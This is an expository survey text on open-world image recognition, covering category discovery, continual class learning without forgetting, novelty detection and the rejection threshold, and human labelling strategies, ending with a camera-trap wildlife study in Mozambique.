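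HypCD no longer leads on new birds with DINO features, where ConGCD, another method from 2025, scored slightly higher at 82.4%. Wang and colleagues' best result on new birds in 2026 was 77.5%, but it used CLIP features, so it does not belong in either column of the table. In *Learning Like Humans*, Han, Ding and colleagues (2026) generate textual concepts for unlabelled images by analogy with labelled ones, to help separate classes that look alike. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) extends the problem to video.

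### How many new classes there are

Nearly all of these results come from systems that were given the number of classes in advance. SimGCD needs this number to set up its prototypes, and k-means needs it to place its centres. Supplying the true number also lets researchers compare how well methods group images without counting errors affecting the comparison. A robot faced with unknown objects, though, would have to estimate the number of classes.

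Vaze and colleagues estimated the number of classes by running k-means on all the images with different numbers of clusters and checking the results on the labelled ones. Accuracy falls if there are too few clusters, because different known classes get merged, or too many, because single classes get split. They kept the number that gave the highest accuracy, using a search procedure to avoid trying every number.

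For the 200 bird species, this gave an estimate of 231 species with DINO features and 211 with DINOv2, according to He and colleagues. Other methods using DINO gave between 170 and 227. An estimate of 231 is 15.5% too high overall, but the system already knows that 100 of the species exist, so it overestimates the number of new species by 31% (131 instead of 100).

Overestimating the number of new classes often does little harm. When Wang and colleagues gave SimGCD 131 new prototypes for birds, its accuracy on new species was 60.2%, compared with 58.1% with the correct 100. Wen and colleagues found that SimGCD tends to leave surplus prototypes nearly unused. Underestimating was much worse in their tests, because the system then concentrated on the known classes.

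Some methods instead estimate the number of classes during training. GPC, the method from the 2023 work on Gaussian mixture models, repeatedly splits and merges clusters while it learns the features, and it estimated 212 species. People can also help by judging whether two pictures show the same class. A procedure tested by He and colleagues uses these judgments, and it estimated 202 species with answers for 0.1% of the possible pairs of labelled bird photographs.

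### Why the right grouping depends on the purpose

A collection of images often has no single correct number of classes. Suppose it contains photographs of male and female blackbirds and male and female house sparrows. They can correctly be sorted into one group of birds, two groups by species, or four groups by species and sex, since males and females look different in both species. The photographs alone do not determine which grouping someone wants.

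In category discovery, the known classes set the granularity, or level of detail, of the new ones. If the labelled classes are species, the system should sort the rest into species too. Checking the number of clusters against labelled images also assumes that the new classes have the same granularity as the known ones. This assumption fails if the known classes are at mixed levels, such as "bird" and "Siamese cat", or if the new classes should be finer than the known ones. For example, the classes "mug" and "plate" give a robot no basis for separating one person's cups from another's.

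Benchmarks accept only one way of grouping the images. If a system sorts 30 photographs of blackbirds into 15 males and 15 females, only one of the two groups can match the class "blackbird", and the other 15 photographs count as errors. A low score can therefore mean that the system found a real distinction that the benchmark ignores. Researchers built the Clevr-4 data set to study this problem by testing methods under different ways of classifying its images. According to He and colleagues, the data set exposed biases in large pretrained networks such as DINO.

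### Discovery from a stream of images

All the methods above work on a complete collection of images, which they can go through many times. In continual category discovery, the system first learns from labelled images and then receives unlabelled collections one after another. It has to find new classes in each while retaining the earlier ones. In some versions of the task, each collection contains only new classes, while others also include known ones.

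In the bird test that He and colleagues used, the system starts with 140 labelled species, and each of three stages adds 20 more, with roughly 20 to 30 photographs of each new species in the stage where it first appears. PromptCCD, which was designed for this task, reached 48.6% on new species. The 2022 method reached 48.2% although it was not designed for the task, and SimGCD reached 33.8%. PromptCCD's lead over the 2022 method was larger on aircraft, at 50.2% to 42.5%. These figures are not comparable with those for a single collection, because the tests divide the species differently and the system must build on its own earlier labels.

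On-the-fly category discovery is even stricter. The system trains only on labelled images of known classes, then must assign each new image to a class as soon as it arrives. Unlike Jafarzadeh and colleagues' system, it cannot first collect similar images in a buffer.

SMILE, the method that introduced this task in 2023, turns each image into a short binary code and treats every distinct code as a class. An image whose code has not occurred before starts a new class, so the system does not need to know the number of classes in advance. If the code records only which features are positive, a photograph of a hammer with the feature vector (0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 0.02) gets the code 1011. A second photograph of the same hammer might have −0.02 as its last feature, which would change the code to 1010 and put the two photographs in different classes.

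A later method, PHE, tolerates such differences. It assigns an image to an existing class if the image's code differs from the class's central code in no more than a set number of places, and otherwise starts a new class. With a limit of one place, both hammers would be in the same class. But if the central code for hammers is 1011, a corkscrew with the code 1111 would be put in that class too, and the system could not separate the corkscrew from the hammers later.

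## Adding a class without forgetting the old ones

Once a person or an algorithm has sorted the robot's rejected pictures, the robot still has to learn the new class. If it keeps training its network on the hammer pictures alone, the network learns to recognise hammers but loses much of its ability to recognise mugs and plates. Researchers call this loss of accuracy on old classes forgetting.

### Why training on new classes erodes the old ones

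Training usually reduces the loss −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. The loss changes with the score zₖ of each class k at the rate pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a hammer picture gets a probability of 0.2 for "hammer", 0.7 for "spatula" and 0.1 for "fork". A training step pushes the hammer score up with a strength of 0.8 and the spatula score down with a strength of 0.7. In ordinary training, spatula pictures would push the spatula score up again. If every training picture shows a hammer, nothing pushes it back up, and the network can reduce its loss by predicting "hammer" for every picture.

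Training also changes the layers that compute the feature vector, which all classes share, to improve recognition of hammers. This may erase a feature that separated mugs from bowls, and without mug pictures the loss does not reflect the damage.

Researchers usually teach classes in groups called tasks. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, measure forgetting after task t as the average drop in accuracy on the earlier tasks:

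forgetting = sum over k < t of (accuracy on task k just after learning it − accuracy on task k now) / (t − 1)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on one earlier task and from 85% to 75% on another, average forgetting is 20 points. A low value can be misleading, because a system that barely learned a class has little accuracy to lose. In one paper's tests, a method called A-GEM forgot less than the paper's own system, but it ended with 25% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the paper's system ended with 70%.

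### Adding a class mean to frozen features

Nearest-class-mean classification avoids forgetting if the network stays frozen, because adding hammers only means storing one more class mean. The old means do not change, so the order of learning makes no difference. In *TAP*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call SimpleCIL, on CIFAR-100. Its final accuracy was 76.63% whether the classes arrived ten at a time or the first fifty arrived together.

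*Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) reports that SimpleCIL still has measured forgetting of about 8% to 12%. The system loses no information about old classes such as mugs, but some images near the edges of those classes are closer to a new class's mean, so it mislabels them.

The main drawback of a frozen network is that its features cannot adapt. If the network gives two aircraft models nearly the same feature vectors, their means stay close together. Training the network later would change the features, and *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that the stored means then become misaligned. *Forward-Only Continual Learning* (2025) describes a compromise called ADAM, which trains small additional modules on the first task, then freezes the whole network and uses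 class means from then on.

### Stored examples and distillation

Systems that continue to train the network need a way to protect the old classes. One is a replay memory, a small store of old training images that the system mixes with the new ones. The stored mug pictures then push the mug score back up during training on hammers. The memory usually has a fixed size, so each class gets a smaller share as classes are added. With room for 2,000 images, a system can keep 100 per class for 20 classes but only 20 per class for 100 classes. Privacy concerns may also rule out storing images, for instance with medical scans.

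Another remedy, distillation, uses the previous version of the network as a teacher. Before training, the system saves a copy of the network. It then penalises the new version for giving different probabilities for the old classes:

distillation loss = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

Here qᵢ is the old network's probability for class i and pᵢ is the new network's. Suppose the old network gives a hammer picture 0.7 for "spatula", 0.2 for "fork" and 0.1 for "mug", and the new one gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is 0.99, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the new network matched the old one. Even a hammer picture therefore helps preserve what the network learned about spatulas, though it helps less with classes that look nothing like a hammer.

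iCaRL, published in 2017, is the classic example of a system that uses both remedies. As Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, summarise it, iCaRL combines distillation with stored representative images of earlier classes. For each class, it chooses images whose average feature vector is close to the class mean. When new classes arrive, it trains the network on the new and stored images together, with a distillation loss for the old classes. It then recomputes the class means from the stored images, using the updated network, and assigns each input to the nearest mean. The means thus keep up with the changing features. DeepNNO later brought a memory and distillation to open-world recognition.

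In Kim and colleagues' tests, iCaRL learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps and reached 51.4% accuracy with a network trained from scratch, compared with 68.9% with a pretrained vision transformer. Cutting its memory from 2,000 images to 1,000 lowered the transformer's accuracy to 67.0%. The pretraining data excluded 389 ImageNet classes similar or identical to those in the tests, so earlier exposure to the test classes does not explain the improvement.

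These tests supplied correct labels for the new classes. When Xiang and colleagues had a system detect and cluster new classes of satellite and aerial images on its own, accuracy with iCaRL fell from 91% to 50% after one round, partly because the new classes contained errors.

### Small added modules

A system can also leave the pretrained weights alone and train a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation does this for a layer with weight matrix W₀ by computing

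output = W₀x + ABx

where A and B are narrow matrices that share a small inner dimension, the rank. If W₀ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. At rank 10, A and B together have only 15,360. If A starts at zero, the layer initially behaves as before. The system can add a new pair of matrices for each task and never change the earlier ones.

HAT, an older method, divides up a single network instead. It learns which neurons matter for each task and blocks changes to any connection between two such neurons. This almost eliminates forgetting, but the network needs to be given an image's task to use the right neurons. In Kim and colleagues' tests, which split the CIFAR-100 classes into ten tasks, HAT classified 84.0% of images correctly when given the task and 41.1% when it had to choose among all the classes. Most of its errors in the second case therefore came from choosing a class from the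 wrong task.

### Class means compared with trained methods

Large pretrained networks have made plain class means competitive. Wang and colleagues compared class means with four methods that train parts of a CLIP-based system. All the methods used the same CLIP network and learned the classes in ten equal stages. The table gives accuracy on all classes after the last stage, including for TAP, Wang and colleagues' own method.

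| Data | Class means | Best of four trained methods | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| Birds | 77.7% | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| Aircraft models | 47.9% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| Cars | 87.4% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Scenes | 75.6% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average of nine data sets | 72.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% |

Class means trail the best trained method by about five points on average and by 13 on aircraft, where the features most need adapting. But training does not always help. One of the four methods, RAPF, averaged 67.4% and scored 24.1% on aircraft, half the accuracy of class means. Wang and colleagues also tested iCaRL with 20 stored images per class, and it beat class means on aircraft with 57.1%. On scenes it reached 51.5%, 24 points below class means, which used no training or stored images.

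TAP does best, and it does so without changing the network. It stores each class's mean and a covariance matrix describing how the class's images spread around that mean, and compares images with classes using a version of the Mahalanobis distance. It also uses CLIP's text features for the class names. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes, using a separate covariance matrix for each class gave 71.2% accuracy, lower than the 74.6% from class means alone, because a class has too few images for a reliable estimate. Blending each matrix with one shared by all classes raised accuracy to 81.3%, and adding the text features and adjusting them to the images raised it to 83.1%. A robot that has no name for object 21 could not use the text features, but it could still get most of the improvement in accuracy.

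*Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) also reports that a classifier based on statistics of frozen CLIP image features beats its competitors in most cases. So much of the gap between class means and trained methods seems to come from storing only the mean, not from freezing the features.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of network. According to *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training* (2025), class means from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached a final accuracy of 86.7% on birds, nine points higher than with CLIP, although ImageNet probably included many of the same species. With ResNet101, an older type of network, *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* found class means 6 to 15 points behind RanPAC, which expands the features with random projections and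 corrects for correlations between them. The gap with training from scratch is far larger. In tests of online learning on CIFAR-100, *LibContinual* (2025) reports a final accuracy of 88.1% for RanPAC on pretrained features and 9.2% for LwF, a distillation method, without pretraining.

### Why learning new classes depends on novelty detection

HAT's difficulty in choosing the right group reflects a general rule. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, divide the recognition of a class into two steps:

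P(class) = P(class within task) × P(task)

Suppose the robot learned its twenty kitchen objects as one task and hammers, pliers and saws as another. When it sees a hammer, it might assign a probability of 0.8 to the tool task and, within that task, 0.9 to "hammer". The overall probability of "hammer" is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Neither factor can exceed 1, so the class probability can be 0.72 only if both factors are at least 0.72. Good performance on both steps is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for a high class probability. With the usual loss, −log P, the losses from the two steps add up to the total loss (0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33).

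The task probability is difficult to estimate because the kitchen model trained without pictures of tools and the tool model trained without pictures of kitchen objects, so neither learned to tell a hammer from a spatula. But each model can judge whether an image is familiar, and the kitchen model should reject a hammer as an unknown class. Kim and colleagues turn these judgments into a task probability by dividing each model's familiarity score by the total. If the tool model gives the hammer 0.9 and the kitchen model gives it 0.225, the tool task gets 0.9 / 1.125 = 0.8. If the kitchen model wrongly gives the hammer 0.9 too, the tool task gets only 0.5, and the probability of "hammer" drops to 0.45, even though the tool model hasn't changed.

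Kim and colleagues prove that the task loss approaches zero as the detectors' losses do, and that a good task predictor can also serve as a good detector for each task. If the robot learns a task whose only class is hammers, P(class within task) is 1, so recognizing a hammer depends entirely on detection.

In ordinary incremental learning, each model has to reject only the classes of the other tasks. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes this from detecting classes that the whole system has never seen. In 2023, Kim and colleagues extended the theorem to these unseen classes by adding "unknown" as another task, whose familiarity is the probability that every model rejects the image. If both models give a corkscrew a familiarity of 0.1, the familiarity of "unknown" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which normalizes to 0.81 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.81),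 or about 0.80.

The theorem rests on the multiplication rule of probability and assumes that classes do not overlap. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it shows what a good system must achieve but not how to build one. In experiments that give it practical support, they replaced HAT's training for each task with CSI, a detection method that, among other things, treats rotated copies of images as additional classes. On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC for telling each task from the others rose from 0.778 with a weaker detector to 0.845, and overall accuracy rose from 41.2% to 63.3%. Some of that gain came from higher accuracy within tasks, which CSI raised from 84.0% to 92.0%. But dividing overall accuracy by accuracy within tasks suggests that the share of images assigned to the right task rose from about 49% to 69%, which would account for most of the gain.

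They also applied the weaker detector to 13 existing methods without retraining them. AUROC and accuracy moved in the same direction for all but LwF, which was strongly biased towards recent classes.

The theorem also suggests another use for a replay memory. Kim and colleagues' system MORE trains each new task's model to reject the stored images as unfamiliar. Halving the memory barely changed MORE's average accuracy over five tests (71.6% to 71.4%), while that of DER++, the best conventional replay method, fell from 66.9% to 62.2%. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a similar method that uses stored images as examples of an "unknown" class. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that an ordinary detector isn't ideal for choosing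 the task because it doesn't use what the system knows about the other tasks, which is information that a detector of entirely new objects doesn't have.

### REAL-OW: adding classes to an object detector without stored images

Detectors such as ORE, PROB and OrthogonalDet store images of old classes. REAL-OW, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the stored images with low-rank modules in a frozen transformer detector. The layers that compute image features use one set of modules for all tasks. This set continues to change, but distillation and a penalty on large changes keep it stable. The later layers, which turn features into boxes and classes, use a separate set of modules for each task.

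To limit interference, the system penalizes a new module for relying on layers that earlier tasks used heavily. The penalty for a layer is the square of the product of the new module's weight and the old module's strength there. For a new weight of 0.5, the penalty is 1 if the old strength is 2, but 0.0025 if it is 0.1.

REAL-OW also needs to recognise unknown objects as objects. Like PROB, it measures how close a candidate lies to the overall distribution of known objects. Without stored images, however, this distribution spreads out as tasks are added. REAL-OW therefore divides the squared Mahalanobis distance by

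1 + β ln(1 + |Σ|)

where |Σ|, the determinant of the covariance matrix, increases with the spread and β is 0.1. If the logarithm is 10, the result is half as large. Training alternates between pulling known objects together and separating their energy scores from those of likely unknowns.

The table shows mAP on M-OWODB, where each task adds 20 classes.

| System | Stores old images | Task 1 classes, after Task 1 | Task 1 classes, after Task 2 | All 80 classes, after Task 4 |
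|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | yes | 56.0% | 52.7% | 25.3% |
| PROB | yes | 59.5% | 55.7% | 31.5% |
| OrthogonalDet | yes | 61.3% | 55.5% | 37.9% |
| REAL-OW | no | 62.6% | 59.4% | 38.7% |

After learning the second task, REAL-OW lost 3.2 points on the first 20 classes, while OrthogonalDet lost 5.8. In a simpler test, a basic detector with stored images scored 54.5% on the Task 1 classes after Task 2, while a version with REAL-OW's modules and no stored images scored 57.9%. Without the training steps that pull known objects together, REAL-OW's score on these classes fell from 59.4% to 47.8%. REAL-OW's unknown recall after Task 1 was 25.5%, close to OrthogonalDet's but well below that of NEST, CROWD and DEUS.

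REAL-OW does less well at adding a single class, which is what the robot with the hammer needs to do. In a PASCAL VOC test with 19 old classes and one new one, it scored 60.7% on the new class, while OrthogonalDet scored 74.9%. REAL-OW still had the higher overall mAP, 77.3% to 75.6%, because 19 of the 20 classes in the average are old.

### How new classes upset the rejection threshold

Even if a system remembers all its old classes, its rejection threshold may no longer work after it learns new ones. Suppose two known classes have means at 0 and 10 on a line, and the system accepts anything within 2 of a mean. It rejects everything between 2 and 8. If it then learns hammers, with a mean at 5, the rejected space between the old classes shrinks from 6 units to 2. An object at 6.5, which the system used to reject as unknown, is now classified as a hammer. If the object is actually a corkscrew,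 which the system hasn't learned, this is a new error.

Such errors accumulate as classes are added. If each class accepted 1% of unknown objects, independently of the others, 20 classes would together accept 18% of them, and 100 classes would accept 63%. Real classes overlap, so the increase would probably be slower.

Some familiarity scores also shift just because there are more classes. Suppose a mug scores 5 for "mug" and 0 for everything else. With 20 classes its maximum softmax probability is 0.89, but with 100 it is only 0.60, so a threshold of 0.7 would start to reject the mug. The energy score rises instead. An unknown object that scores 0 for every class has an energy score of 3.0 with 20 classes and 4.6 with 100, so a threshold of 4 would start to accept it.

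Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* that the regions for different tasks can overlap in feature space as a network learns, which makes unknown objects harder to reject. In their example, a robot that learns "dog" from golden retrievers correctly rejects a wolf, but calls it a dog after more training on Labradors. Making each task's region more compact helped detect unknown objects between tasks, but made it harder to detect those that resembled classes within a task. They conclude that detecting unknowns and learning new classes affect each other, whereas earlier work treated them as independent.

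A shared threshold can also be too strict for new classes. *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (2026) examined class means computed from only five images. The peculiarities of individual images do not average out in so small a sample, and the mean's similarity to other images of the class fell to between 72% (dogs) and 87% (aircraft) of its normal level. If dog images normally have a similarity of 0.75 to their class mean, images of a new breed would average about 0.54, and a threshold of 0.6 would reject most of them.

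Forgetting can also make a system mistake a known object for a new one. *Continual Novelty Detection* (2021) treats forgotten images as a separate group, alongside known and unknown ones. If the robot forgets what one of its mugs looks like and flags it as unknown, a person can easily correct the mistake, but a system that labels its own clusters might create a second class for mugs.

The system therefore has to set the threshold again after each addition. Pictures of hammers that served as unknowns when it was last set must now count as known, and the system needs other unknowns to replace them. It also needs held-out images of the old classes, which a system without a memory does not have. Such a system could instead store the typical range of scores for each class, but these ranges stay accurate only while the features are frozen. Scores that depend on the number of classes would still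 need to be corrected.

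## People as the source of labels

When a robot groups its rejected pictures, the grouping doesn't identify one group as hammers or reveal that two others both show corkscrews. A person can supply both facts in seconds. But people have limited time and make mistakes, so it matters which pictures the robot shows them and how.

### What researchers assume about the oracle

In most experiments, the oracle is a data set's existing labels, so its answers are immediate and treated as correct. It also supplies many labelled examples of each new class along with its name. In Rudd and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, each new class came with about 1,300 labelled images.

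A person who tells a robot "that's a hammer" labels one object. The label may come days after the robot took the picture, when the object is back in a drawer, and it may be wrong, for example if the object is a mallet. The robot has to keep the picture until someone labels it, and then find more pictures of hammers by itself.

Some recent work drops one or another of these assumptions. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026), a paper on searching for rare categories, points out that a user cannot label hundreds of images at a time. It asks for ten labels per round, for at most 25 rounds, although the labels still come from the data set and not from a live user.

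*FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026) starts with one picture of the target class and one picture of something else. It retrieves images with similar feature vectors from a large collection, ranks them by how likely they are to show the class, and presents the top ones to a person, who accepts or rejects each. When too few of the suggestions are right, it adds images on which several classifiers disagree. In tests with 10% of the answers wrong, it still beat every method it was compared with on all five data sets when using CLIP features, and on three of the five when using DINOv2 features. At higher error rates, an older method that always presents the most likely match held up better.

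### Why uncertainty is a poor guide to what to ask

Active learning is the study of how a system should choose the images that people label. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, is to pick the images whose predicted classes are least certain. This makes sense if every image belongs to a known class, because the labels settle doubtful cases, such as whether an image shows a plate or a mug seen from above.

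Uncertainty sampling works badly when the collection also contains unknown objects. In the earlier example with four known classes, the maximum softmax probability was 0.25 for the corkscrew and 0.73 for the mug seen from above, so the robot would ask about the corkscrew first. That question is wasted if the owner only wants the robot to get better at mugs and plates. Even for an owner who wants it to learn new objects, the robot would pass over the hammer, because the classifier labelled it "spatula" with a probability of 0.95. It might also ask about shadows and blurred pictures that nobody needs to name.

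*Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (Zong and Huang, 2025) traces the problem to confusing epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and is high for images unlike the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity between classes. For a classifier of dogs and wolves, a bulldog has high epistemic uncertainty if the training dogs looked very different, while a sled dog that resembles a wolf has high aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty means little for an object outside the known classes, such as a corkscrew shown to a classifier of mugs and plates, because the object isn't a borderline case between those classes.

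### Choosing images of known classes

In *Active Learning for Open-set Annotation*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied the case where unknown objects are irrelevant. Their example is a company that wants to train a sports photograph classifier from a collection that also contains pictures of cats and pianos. They judged a method by its precision, the share of questions in each batch that concern known classes, and its recall, the share of all known-class images in the collection found so far.

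Their method, LfOSA, trains two networks, the sports classifier and a detector that has one output for each known class and one for "unknown". For each known class, LfOSA takes the highest activation value of each image that the detector assigns to that class. These values tend to be larger for real members of the class. LfOSA fits two overlapping bell curves to them and computes the probability that each image belongs to the upper curve. Annotators label the images with the highest probabilities. Any cats and pianos among these images become training examples for the detector's "unknown" output.

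On CIFAR-100 with 20 known classes, LfOSA's recall was on average 34.3 points higher than random selection's. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection in most tests. Precision can be misleading late in the process. With two known classes on CIFAR-10, LfOSA's precision fell to 20% in the tenth batch because it had already found 96.7% of the known-class images.

LfOSA favours the most typical pictures, which add little to what the classifier has learned. Zong and Huang's method, EAOA, therefore works in two steps. To choose 1,500 images, it might first take the 7,500 that most probably belong to known classes and then pick the 1,500 most ambiguous of these. If p is the maximum softmax probability, the formula for ambiguity simplifies to log(1 − p), so the second step is close to ordinary uncertainty sampling. It works because the first step has already filtered out likely unknowns.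 EAOA adjusts the size of the first selection after each round to keep precision near 60%. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (Lyu and Beksi, 2026) also filters out likely unknowns before looking for informative images.

E²OAL, a system by Zong and colleagues, uses annotators' answers about irrelevant images, which the other methods leave largely unused. Annotators mark these images only as "unknown". The system then clusters them and trains the network to tell the clusters apart, as if they were additional classes. This improves the features for the known classes too.

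The table shows their results after ten rounds of 1,500 questions. Accuracy covers only the known classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs from 200 classes.

| How the system chooses | CIFAR-100, 20 known classes | CIFAR-100, 40 known classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 40 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 64.5% | 55.5% | 43.3% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 62.3% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
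| LfOSA | 70.3% | 58.5% | 51.3% |
| EAOA | 74.6% | 63.5% | 53.3% |
| E²OAL, without training on unknowns | 75.9% | 63.9% | 54.7% |
| E²OAL | 82.2% | 68.0% | 57.1% |

With 20 known classes on CIFAR-100, fewer than a fifth of the images in the pool belong to known classes, so asking people to label 15,000 random images would yield about 2,800 from known classes. Zong and colleagues found 7,934 when they selected images only by how likely they were to belong to known classes. But E²OAL's lead over EAOA in this test comes mostly from training on the unknowns rather than from choosing better images to label. Raising its target precision from 40% to 70% changed the final accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

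In a preliminary test, Zong and colleagues also gave the network the true classes of the unknown images, which helped more consistently than labeling them all "unknown". This suggests that an object's name is useful to a robot even if nobody will ever ask for the object.

### Choosing images of new classes

In an open-world system, unlike in LfOSA, most questions should be about new classes. *Active Generalized Category Discovery* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added such questions to SimGCD, the category discovery method that trains a prototype for every class, and allowed 500 questions in five rounds.

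The rule selects only from images that SimGCD assigns to new classes, and picks the same number from each class. With 100 new bird species and 100 questions per round, that means one question per species. At first it picks the images SimGCD is most confident about, because the new clusters are still unreliable and a typical example helps to stabilize them. Once the match between clusters and labels stops changing much, it switches to ambiguous images, which help to refine the boundaries.

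Before training on the annotators' answers, the system uses the Hungarian algorithm to match their class labels to SimGCD's prototypes, based on all the images labelled so far. Without this step, if an annotator labels a bird species as class 9 and SimGCD has been using prototype 8 for it, training would teach the network to assign that species to the wrong prototype. To keep the matching stable, the system takes the predictions used for it from a running average of recent versions of the network.

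The next table gives accuracy on new classes, measured on separate test images.

| How the system chooses | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 41.2% | 14.1% | 32.5% |
| At random | 60.6% | 35.1% | 49.4% |
| Highest entropy | 56.2% | 31.4% | 35.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | 66.7% | 39.3% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any labels at all. For birds, asking about randomly chosen images accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained. Choosing by entropy, a form of uncertainty sampling, was again worse than choosing at random. On CIFAR-100, only 44% of the questions chosen by entropy concerned new classes, compared with 52% for random selection and 71% for Ma and colleagues' rule. But a larger share of questions about new classes did not always bring higher accuracy. On cars, the share was 64% for entropy and 57% for random selection, yet entropy gave lower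 accuracy.

Spreading the questions evenly across classes also helped. When Ma and colleagues dropped the equal quota per class, accuracy on new bird classes fell to 63.2%. The quota relies on SimGCD's predictions of the new classes, so a hammer that SimGCD misclassifies as a spatula still cannot be chosen.

### Correcting groups instead of labelling single images

In all these methods, a person is asked about one image at a time. *OpenGCD* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) sorts the rejected images before a person sees them. It uses semi-supervised k-means with stored images of the known classes. This returns some wrongly rejected mugs to the mug class and puts the remaining images into new groups. A person then looks through each group, moves misplaced images to where they belong and names the group. The person can also add a group or merge two that show the same thing.

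Suppose the system has sorted 1,000 images into 20 groups of 50, and each group has a purity of 90%, meaning that 45 of its images show the same class. Labelling the images singly takes 1,000 answers. With groups, the person gives 20 names and corrects 100 misfits, 120 answers in all. In general, for N images in C groups of purity p, the number is

answers = C + N × (1 − p)

At a purity of 70% it rises to 320, and at 50% to 520.

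Counting only answers exaggerates the saving, because the person still has to look at all 1,000 pictures to find the misfits. If a glance takes half a second and an answer takes five seconds, labeling the pictures one at a time takes about 92 minutes and labeling them in groups takes about 18. That saves 80% of the time, compared with the 88% saving in answers.

Naming the groups without correcting them takes only 20 answers, but 100 images then get a wrong label and go into the training data of the new classes. Some training methods can tolerate a share of wrong labels. The greater danger is that the mislabeled images may all belong to one class that has no group of its own. If all 100 show corkscrews, five in each group, corkscrews are the most common object in the collection, but someone who only names groups would never discover them.

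Even a careful person can't catch other errors. If the clustering assigns a new object to a known class, the object doesn't appear in any of the groups that the person checks. Gao and colleagues attribute their method's slightly lower accuracy, compared with labelling every rejected image individually, to this problem. After the last classes were added on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 50.4% with group labels and 50.9% with individual labels. At an earlier stage on bird images, it was 45.9% and 47.7%.

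A purity of 90% is realistic only for easy classes. Gao and colleagues score the grouping by the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and new classes, which is low if either is low (60% and 20% give 30%). One version of OpenGCD scored 68.5%, 91.7% and 94.5% in three successive rounds on CIFAR-10, but only 29.6%, 7.3% and 32.0% on the 200 bird species. With groups that poor, the person would have to re-sort much of the collection.

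### A camera-trap study in Mozambique

In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the cycle to photographs from 60 motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park. They had 630,544 images in 55 categories, including empty pictures and fires. To imitate two seasons, they used 26 categories in the first round and 41 in the second. The other 14 categories served as unknowns, both to train the system to give unfamiliar images low confidence and to test it. These included rare animals such as pangolins and vague labels such as "unknown antelope".

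After the first round, the system gave low confidence to 90.1% of test images from the 14 unknown categories when it used an energy score with this training, compared with 59.3% when it used softmax probabilities. But it had trained on other images of the same categories. The second round was a fairer test because it included 15 species the system had never seen. The system flagged 75.7% of those images and accepted the rest as known animals.

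In the second round, people labelled the 21.3% of images for which the system's predictions had low confidence. The system used its own predictions as pseudo-labels for the rest, and 92.4% of these were correct. The paper's counts for each category add up to about 23,200 images labelled by people. Most of these showed animals the system had already learned to recognise, and only about 1,400 (6%) showed new species.

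Miao and colleagues compared the updated system with an ordinary network trained on human labels for every image.

| Training in the second round | Images labelled by people | Average accuracy, all 41 categories | Average accuracy, 15 new species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| Miao and colleagues' system | 21.3% | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| The same, without pseudo-labels and help for rare species | 21.3% | 69.2% | 61.2% |

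This does not mean that fewer labels are better, because the full system also used a technique that applies features learned from common species to rare ones, and the ordinary network did not. The averages also count every category equally, regardless of how many images it has. Accuracy on servals, with 41 training images, rose from 45% to 60%, but accuracy on warthogs, with 17,400, fell from 87.4% to 79.7%.

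Miao and colleagues then ran the system on 623,333 new, unlabelled photographs from the same cameras. It was confident about 78.7% of them. Two experts checked a random 1,000 of these confident predictions and agreed with 88.6%. If that rate holds for all the confident predictions, about 56,000 photographs were given wrong labels that nobody would check. Two species, African wild dogs and leopards, had appeared in the park since the earlier photographs were taken. The system flagged 20 of the 24 wild dog photographs and 4 of the 5 leopard photographs. The study did not include a further round of training on these species.

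*Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) describes a newer camera-trap system that uses a vision-language model instead of a human annotator to name new species. The test used recorded pictures from 30 camera locations.

### Human error and the cost of a second opinion

Miao and colleagues estimate that one trained expert needs about 200 working days to label a million camera-trap images, or 5,000 a day. At that speed, labeling all 623,333 new photographs would take 125 days, and labeling only the flagged ones would take 27. The actual time saved is probably smaller, because the flagged photographs are the difficult ones, with animals half hidden or in the dark.

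Projects that rely on volunteers usually show each picture to 5 to 20 people and combine their answers. The combined answers agree with experts about 97% of the time, which leaves about 30,000 errors in a million images. Labeling that many images would take 1,000 to 4,000 working days if volunteers worked as fast as the expert.

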